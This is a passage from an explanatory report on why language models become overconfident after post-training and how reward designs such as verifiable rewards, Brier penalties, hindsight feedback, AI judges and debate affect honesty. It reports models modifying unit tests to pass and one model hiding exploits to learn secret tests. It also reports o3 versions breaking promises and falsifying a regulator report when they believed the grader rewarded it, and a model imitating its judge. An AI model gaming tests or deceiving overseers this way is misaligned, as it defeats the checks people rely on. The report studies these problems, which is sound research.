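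Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory by sampling many answers, grouping those with the same meaning and treating the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-trained models were not. Pretrained models also lost their calibration, without any human feedback, when they reasoned step by step. The theory predicts this because a model can't estimate how often it will reach an answer that it hasn't worked out yet.

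With reasoning models, it also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. After it finished, though, its confidence was a better guide to which attempts to trust than the confidence of models trained in other ways.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

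People's preferences could still add to the problem. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer.

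Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally contains no confidence scores, so this isn't direct evidence that people like high ones. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps a preference for assertive wording.

The effect on trained models was smaller than their account suggests. They write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error in nine of their 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence on these problems rose from 98.5% to 99.6%.

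By the same calculation, stated confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The model had learned to state very high confidence before reinforcement learning began.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

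$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. An answer that scores one unit above average gains 0.8 if the model claims 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it claims 10%. For an answer one unit below average, the signs are reversed.

With this adjustment, Llama's calibration error on common-sense questions fell from 0.173 to 0.046, and accuracy barely changed. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better than before, at 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model had mostly become less confident in all its answers. Neither correction uses known right answers, so both teach the model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly. If the reward model has learned the Galileo legend, the model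 will learn to state it with high confidence.

### Newer models, stage by stage

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The average calibration error of the models' probabilities rose from about 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the rise came from post-training itself, and about 0.03 from putting the question in a chat format. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the largest Llama to 0.36 for the smallest Gemma.

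The finished models' stated confidence was also less accurate. When researchers asked for a percentage, the average error rose from 0.39 to 0.61. These figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. The models were also, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user had supplied the same answer.

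Two studies followed open models through separate stages of post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked each version of Tülu 3 about 22,000 factual questions and counted near-certain answers, those with an average token probability of at least 95%. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured the calibration error of OLMo 2 on trivia questions:

| After this stage | Tülu 3: near-certain but wrong, share of all questions | Tülu 3: near-certain answers that were right | OLMo 2: error of probabilities | OLMo 2: error of stated confidence |
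|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.28% | 96% | | |
| Imitation | 1.16% | 92% | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.79% | 88% | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Verifiable rewards | 3.83% | 87% | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Probabilities became more overconfident at every stage, including the last, in which programs checked the answers. OLMo 2's stated confidence became better calibrated over the same stages, possibly because the model got better at following the instruction to give a probability. Preference training can therefore appear to harm or help OLMo 2's calibration, depending on the measure.

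The exact figures for Tülu 3 need some caution because Huang and colleagues' counts vary between experiments. For the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, they report 63, 97 and 186 near-certain errors in different experiments. The count rises after post-training in all of these experiments.

Imitation doesn't always make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained a finished 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning, on the same data with three methods. Imitating the model's own answers lowered its calibration error to 0.034. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and direct preference optimisation gave a similar result. Imitation uses much the same loss as pretraining, so it can restore calibration when the examples match the model's knowledge.

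### Training a model to flatter

A model that learns to agree with falsehoods might also assign them higher probabilities. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* with three versions of Qwen3-8B, leaving one unchanged and training another to imitate correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Sahoo trained the third to be sycophantic, using reinforcement learning on prompts that each contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for anything else, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

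On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the unchanged model, 0.099 after imitation and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38 for the sycophantic model against the unchanged model and 0.41 against the imitation model). Gaps at least this large would appear about 40% of the time even if the training had no effect. The study didn't find the collapse its title refers to, but it can't rule out a small effect, because Sahoo estimates that detecting an increase of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

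The experiment also differs from typical RLHF because the reward came from a list of keywords and the training was short. Sahoo describes the starting model as both pretrained and instruction-tuned, and it corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before the experiment began. The 0.097 therefore already included any overconfidence from the model's earlier post-training.

### Lost calibration and lost knowledge

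A model's probabilities can be badly calibrated and still be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, a model might assign 99% to answers that are right 85% of the time and 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. Changing the temperature can then correct most of the error. Sahoo used a more flexible rescaling, which reduced the sycophantic model's calibration error from 0.107 to 0.042. The unchanged model's error was 0.060 after the same rescaling.

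Tan and colleagues recovered calibrated confidence from a post-trained model's internal state. They trained a linear map from the model's last internal state to the corresponding state of its pretrained version, then used the pretrained model's output layer to compute the confidence. Training the map did not require knowing the correct answers. On trivia questions, the map reduced OLMo 2's calibration error from 0.212 to 0.031, so post-training had evidently not erased the information needed for calibration. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the error fell only from 0.440 to 0.271.

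Someone who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell which ones are right. A common test is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. Huang and colleagues found that for pretrained models, this kind of test separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. For finished models the score was 0.51, because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Lowering all the probabilities doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones if both look equally certain.

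### Calibrated models that still mislead

As DeVilling points out, calibrated probabilities don't help readers if the model states every answer flatly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on plain answers almost as often as on ones that expressed certainty (86% and 89% of the time), but relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

The same study found that a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers means a 99.7% preference for the plain one. The reward model also scored emphatic answers lower than plain ones, so it did not favour confidence in general, but training a language model against it would remove hedges quickly. Raising the temperature, which had corrected the probabilities in Kadavath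 and colleagues' experiment, did not make models hedge more than they emphasised.

DeVilling suggests matching the wording to the model's confidence, with flat statements above 90%, a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. This would work only if the model's confidence were already calibrated.

Abstaining also requires deciding how much confidence is enough to answer. Leading models with similar knowledge differ greatly in how often they guess, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) follows Kalai and colleagues in blaming the way tests are scored. Asking a model to abstain when unsure may not be enough. Huang and colleagues tried this and four other remedies that need no retraining, and found that they removed at most about 8% of near-certain errors when the model had to keep at least 97% of its near-certain right answers.

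### How much human feedback contributes

The evidence that post-training makes models' probabilities overconfident is strong, at least for open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but the evidence that human feedback in particular is responsible is much weaker. In Tülu 3, imitation accounts for about a quarter of the increase in near-certain errors, preference optimisation for just under half, and verifiable rewards for the rest. In OLMo 2, more than three-quarters of the final calibration error was already present after imitation. Human raters can't be responsible for all of the preference optimisation share in Tülu 3, because its preferences came largely from a model judge.

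In Leng and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning added a couple of percentage points or less to the models' stated confidence, which was already close to certainty. Their reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, so stronger optimisation could add more.

Human feedback is most likely to affect how confidently a model words its answers. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed fewer errors in answers that sounded authoritative, so a reward model trained on such judgements will probably score plain assertion above hedging. If an answer key checks only the final answer, "Lippershey" and "probably Lippershey" get the same score, but a rater may well prefer the shorter one.

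## Rewards checked against facts, tests and outcomes

Developers can base a reward on a known solution, the result of running a program, a proof or a document instead of a rater's impression. They can also wait to collect users' feedback until the users know how the advice turned out.

### Known answers and unit tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is easiest to apply to maths and programming. For a maths problem, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the solution. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. The model receives no reward for a wrong result, even if its explanation is fluent.

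When only the final answer is checked, a model that reaches the right number through a false step gets the full reward. This kind of training therefore does little to make the explanation accurate, although that is the part a user is most likely to read. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, its wrong programs became harder for people to catch.

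A model that can edit files can also change the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to modify the test files. The paper also cites a June 2026 evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

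### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are much harder to fool. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the idea is to remove "expertise and persuasion" from the process.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. It implies two other central conjectures, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. According to 杨's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and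 OpenAI published both.

Someone reading a written proof might let a doubtful step pass because the surrounding text sounds expert. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so writing style can't affect the result. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors that human experts had missed, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

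Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of code, while the theorem fits in a sentence. Mistakes are still possible, though. In May 2026, Meta published a paper that claimed to formalise 26 maths textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors.

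Much new mathematics is also announced without a formal proof. Only about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 included one. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of these results, OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". Along with local smoothing, OpenAI announced a physics result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. OpenAI turned to a group of physicists for that result.

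OpenAI used Lean to check a finished proof, but Lean's checks can also guide training. Google's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs for Mathematical Olympiad problems, and had to try again whenever Lean rejected one. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* cautions that such tools must be tuned to each application and are a poor fit for chatbots. Few of the questions people ask chatbots have a formal statement.

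### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Even when a question has a known answer, a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing over abstaining, for the same reason that right-or-wrong test scores do. In training, the effect also depends on how the algorithm compares answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

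Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the library's opening date, giving seven wrong years and one "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, all eight attempts score −1 and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the years is instead right by luck, the average rises to −0.75. The lucky guess scores well above that average, while "I don't know" and the wrong years score below it. Under this reward, abstaining can never score above the average, and it scores below the average whenever any attempt succeeds.

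Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed only the score for abstention, setting it to 0. The average score in the first group is then −0.875, so the algorithm makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong years less likely. In general, this reward reinforces abstention when a group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This threshold corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

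They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The results on new CRAG questions were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

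The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and almost never abstained. The TruthRL model's share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. On a subset of questions that hardly any method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other model answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

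RLHF helped a little here, but only with the documents. Without them, RLHF lowered Llama's accuracy from 32.1% to 20.7% and raised its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8%, averaged over four sets of questions. On the same measures, TruthRL left accuracy almost unchanged at 31.0% and cut wrong answers to 20.5%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried scores of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 works best. With a score of $a$, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$, so their three settings correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model with the highest threshold was wrong least often (15.8%) but also right less often (50.5%). The best score for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and their conclusion rests on a measure that subtracts one point per error. If it subtracted three,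 the 0.5 setting would score 3.1 and the 0 setting −1.6.

Training a model to imitate abstention worked less well, as Goldberg had warned. The researchers sampled 256 of the model's answers to each training question and, when none was right, made "I don't know" the target answer. They then trained the model on these targets. On a set of school maths problems, this model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The original model had got 83.0% right, and the TruthRL model got 84.6%.

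### What happened with o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that the company released in April 2025, made the problem of guessing widely known. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported these results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the previous model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

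o3 knew more than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right ones and more wrong ones, and the company said that it needed more research to understand why. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer about 37% of the time and o3 about 8%. Heavy training on right-or-wrong rewards would have this effect, but OpenAI didn't publish a version of o3 trained with a different reward, so the cause remains uncertain.

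Later models did better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of factual claims containing errors was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3 on typical ChatGPT prompts with web browsing available. This result and the SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that developers can train reasoning models to guess less. But progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed often in November 2026.

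### Paying for honest confidence

Users still can't tell whether a model that abstains below 50% confidence is 55% or 95% sure of an answer it gives. Developers can have the model state its confidence $c$ with each answer and penalise it by the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong.

Take a model that is 40% sure of an answer. If it reports 90%, it expects a penalty of $0.4 \times 0.1^2 + 0.6 \times 0.9^2 = 0.49$. If it reports 40%, it expects $0.4 \times 0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.24$. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

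$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $c = p$, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence.

The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, is zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by answering every question with nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) showed that this happens in practice in their comparison *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They also tested the obvious fix, a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. An honest model's expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always increases with its chance of being right. Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. For a question that the model has a 40%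 chance of getting right, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions supplied with source texts, after removing two of the texts at random. A question became harder if a removed text was relevant to it. Accuracy depended on the reward as follows:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
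|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model was giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The damage was hard to predict from the formula alone, because the same reward did almost no harm on one set of maths problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

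Models trained for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident. Adding the single Brier penalty made the small Qwen model well calibrated on maths problems with little loss of accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues also proved that scoring a model with rewards of this kind is equivalent to giving it the test that Kalai and colleagues proposed at every confidence target at once. A model that states 40% confidence in effect answers when the target is below 40% and abstains when it is higher. The Brier version adds up the results across all targets, giving more weight to the lower ones.

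These experiments used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and every reward in them required knowing whether the answer was right.

### Checking claims against sources

Most answers people want are longer than a name or a number and mix true claims with false ones. Researchers can split such an answer into claims and check each one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this with FactTune in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write several answers to a question, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the answers with more support. Its error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF.

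In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced FLAME, which used a similar reward alongside ordinary training for helpfulness, but only on prompts that called for facts. They found that the usual reward encouraged longer, more detailed answers, which left more room for false claims.

Later methods score the model's current answers during reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RLFH. The model splits its own answer into small facts, checks each against external sources, and receives a reward for each fact at the words where it appears. A false date in an otherwise good paragraph therefore lowers the reward only for the date.

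A model rewarded only for accuracy can easily raise its score by saying less. If a biography of Lippershey makes ten claims and the sources support seven, it scores 70%. Deleting the other three raises the score to 100%, and so does deleting everything except the statement that Lippershey made spectacles. RLFH therefore also scores how informative each fact is. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models exploited accuracy-only rewards by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. When the researchers also rewarded detail and relevance, hallucination fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers became 23% more detailed.

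In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, giving an answer 1 if the retrieved documents contradicted nothing in it and 0 otherwise. This reduced hallucination in long answers by 39.3%. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" more often, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on one test and 21.7% fewer on another.

All these methods depend on finding the right document. Search systems for language models usually represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions and fetch those nearest to the query. According to Communications of the ACM, the system may fetch the wrong text when several lie close together. For an obscure fact there may be no document, and a method that requires a supporting document will then penalise the answer "1911" for the library even though it is correct.

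The sources can also share the model's errors, as when a search returns the Galileo legend. Wikipedia is a better source than most, but models train on it too, so they may have already learned its errors. Checking claims one at a time also misses paltering, because each claim is true.

### Feedback after the consequences

Feedback given after the consequences can expose paltering, because the customer may by then have found out what the adviser left out. Liang and colleagues applied this idea in reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to predict how useful the advice will be, and the advice influences that prediction, so an assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. In RLHS, a second model simulates what happens after the purchase, without seeing what the assistant said, and the rater then judges the conversation.

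Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who each had to buy a product with a required feature. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 straight after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product had the feature:

| Training | First rating | Second rating | Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | Regretted the purchase |
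|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant. People's first ratings also correlated with how well they had chosen after hindsight training, but there was no significant correlation after training on immediate feedback.

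The benefit partly carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with hindsight.

The shop was an unusually favourable setting because the simulation had a table of every product's true features. For most real advice, a model would have to simulate the outcome from its own knowledge. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant still has no incentive to distort the user's expectations, since the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said. That is true, but training will reinforce any factual error that the assistant and the simulation share.

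Real outcomes avoid this problem but have others. They can take years to appear and may depend on much besides the advice. People also see only the consequences of what they chose. In the experiment, participants who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about it, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lost any approval. Many false beliefs also have no consequences for the person who holds them. Someone who believes that Galileo invented the telescope, for example, will probably never have a reason to complain.

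### Models that side with the grader

Even a well-founded reward can unintentionally teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that aims at reward and one that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. To detect it, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

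They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. None of the documents described how a model had responded, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

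The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator.

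Because honesty is a loaded subject, the researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents set users against the leadership and didn't involve a grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

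Another check used Redwood's two models, which had learned to tamper with unit tests. In one test of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the tampering version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the tampering version. The documents didn't mention tampering, so the training had apparently taught both models something more general than how to tamper with tests.

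The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, possibly because they all mentioned honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

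Replacing raters with programs therefore does not by itself stop a model from learning to please its grader. A confident tone doesn't raise a program's score, and if the program's tests are sound, the model has to do the task correctly to pass them. But a model that has learned to look for the grader may also do so in conversations where the only available grader is the user.

### Questions that have no ready test

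Grading against an answer key can leave a faithful answer without credit when the facts are uncertain. If the key for "Who invented the telescope?" lists "Hans Lippershey", then "Galileo" is correctly marked wrong, but the most faithful answer, that nobody knows for certain, also gets no credit. To write a better key, someone would have to read the history and decide how much doubt the answer should express.

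Research cannot produce an answer key for many of the questions users ask, such as whether they treated a friend unfairly, whether their novel is any good, or which of two job offers to accept. Raters' preference for agreement tends to be strongest on personal and moral questions, which are also the hardest to write tests for.

Developers can hope that honesty learned on testable questions spreads to untestable ones, and there is some evidence for this. Training with TruthRL on CRAG alone made models less likely to answer wrongly on three other sets of questions, and hindsight training in a shop setting improved scores on general tests of hallucination. But researchers could score all of those tests only because the questions had right answers. A person or another model still has to judge whether a model also becomes more candid about a user's novel.

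## Checks supplied by other models and by the model's own internals

Where no test exists, a developer can ask another model to check an answer, or look for signs of error inside the model that wrote it. Either check is less useful the more often it misses the same errors as existing checks.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 4% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$). If they always miss the same errors, the joint figure is 20% and the second checker adds nothing. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ whose misses have correlation $\rho$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula

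$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

With both miss rates at 20%, this comes to $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

A more accurate second checker can make up for being less independent of the first. If each checker misses 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.25, both will miss the same 8% of errors. That figure stays at 8% if the correlation rises to 0.5 but the second checker misses only 10%.

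### How independent models are of one another

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

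$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, picking the better of two answers, which is close to what judges do in training.

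*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate judges may therefore miss fewer errors but be more likely to miss the same ones.

### Feedback from written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model compares answers in place of human raters. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution". The model answers prompts, criticises each answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developer uses those choices to train the reward model.

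The judge need not know more than the model in training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites evidence that the method works even when both start out as the same model. That makes sense if a model can recognise a fault more easily than it can avoid it. A judge that follows the principle "prefer answers that admit real uncertainty" could favour a careful answer about the telescope over an unqualified one. But if the judge and the model both learned the Galileo legend, the principle "prefer true answers" won't help. A principle can also reward agreement by accident, as the rubric for social harmony did.

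A judge model that can search the web doesn't have to rely only on its own memory. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built one at Google DeepMind to check single sentences from Gemini's answers. It split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, quoted it and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, its most common verdict across 50 runs per sentence was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority verdict.

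On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the judge's runs agreed. The judge was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the judge overall, but they helped because they made some of their errors on different sentences.

These figures are for a judge that no model was being trained to satisfy. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against a weaker judge learned to insert commentary that imitated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

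### Critics that help raters find errors

A critic model points out possible errors, and a person makes the final judgment. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs, they could tell whether a critique had found a real one. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings with ordinary RLHF.

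CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with it reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested critics on harder material, 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They had 45 scientists grade 2,960 criticisms of these papers. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer mentioned. But different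 AI reviewers made similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. Adding one AI critic to a human panel therefore looks much more useful than adding a second.

A critic can also make a rater less independent. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of their judge's output for the sentences it was unsure about. When raters saw the judge's verdict and reasoning, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the judge was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped and the judge's full output made them less accurate.

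### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. A judge who couldn't find an error alone may be able to confirm it once the opposing model points it out.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way on the same maths problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and the weaker judge decided whether the final answer was right. If the judge gave the writer a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$. The results on new problems were:

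| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It also prevented the later fall in accuracy seen with the judge alone, which matters more than the two extra points.

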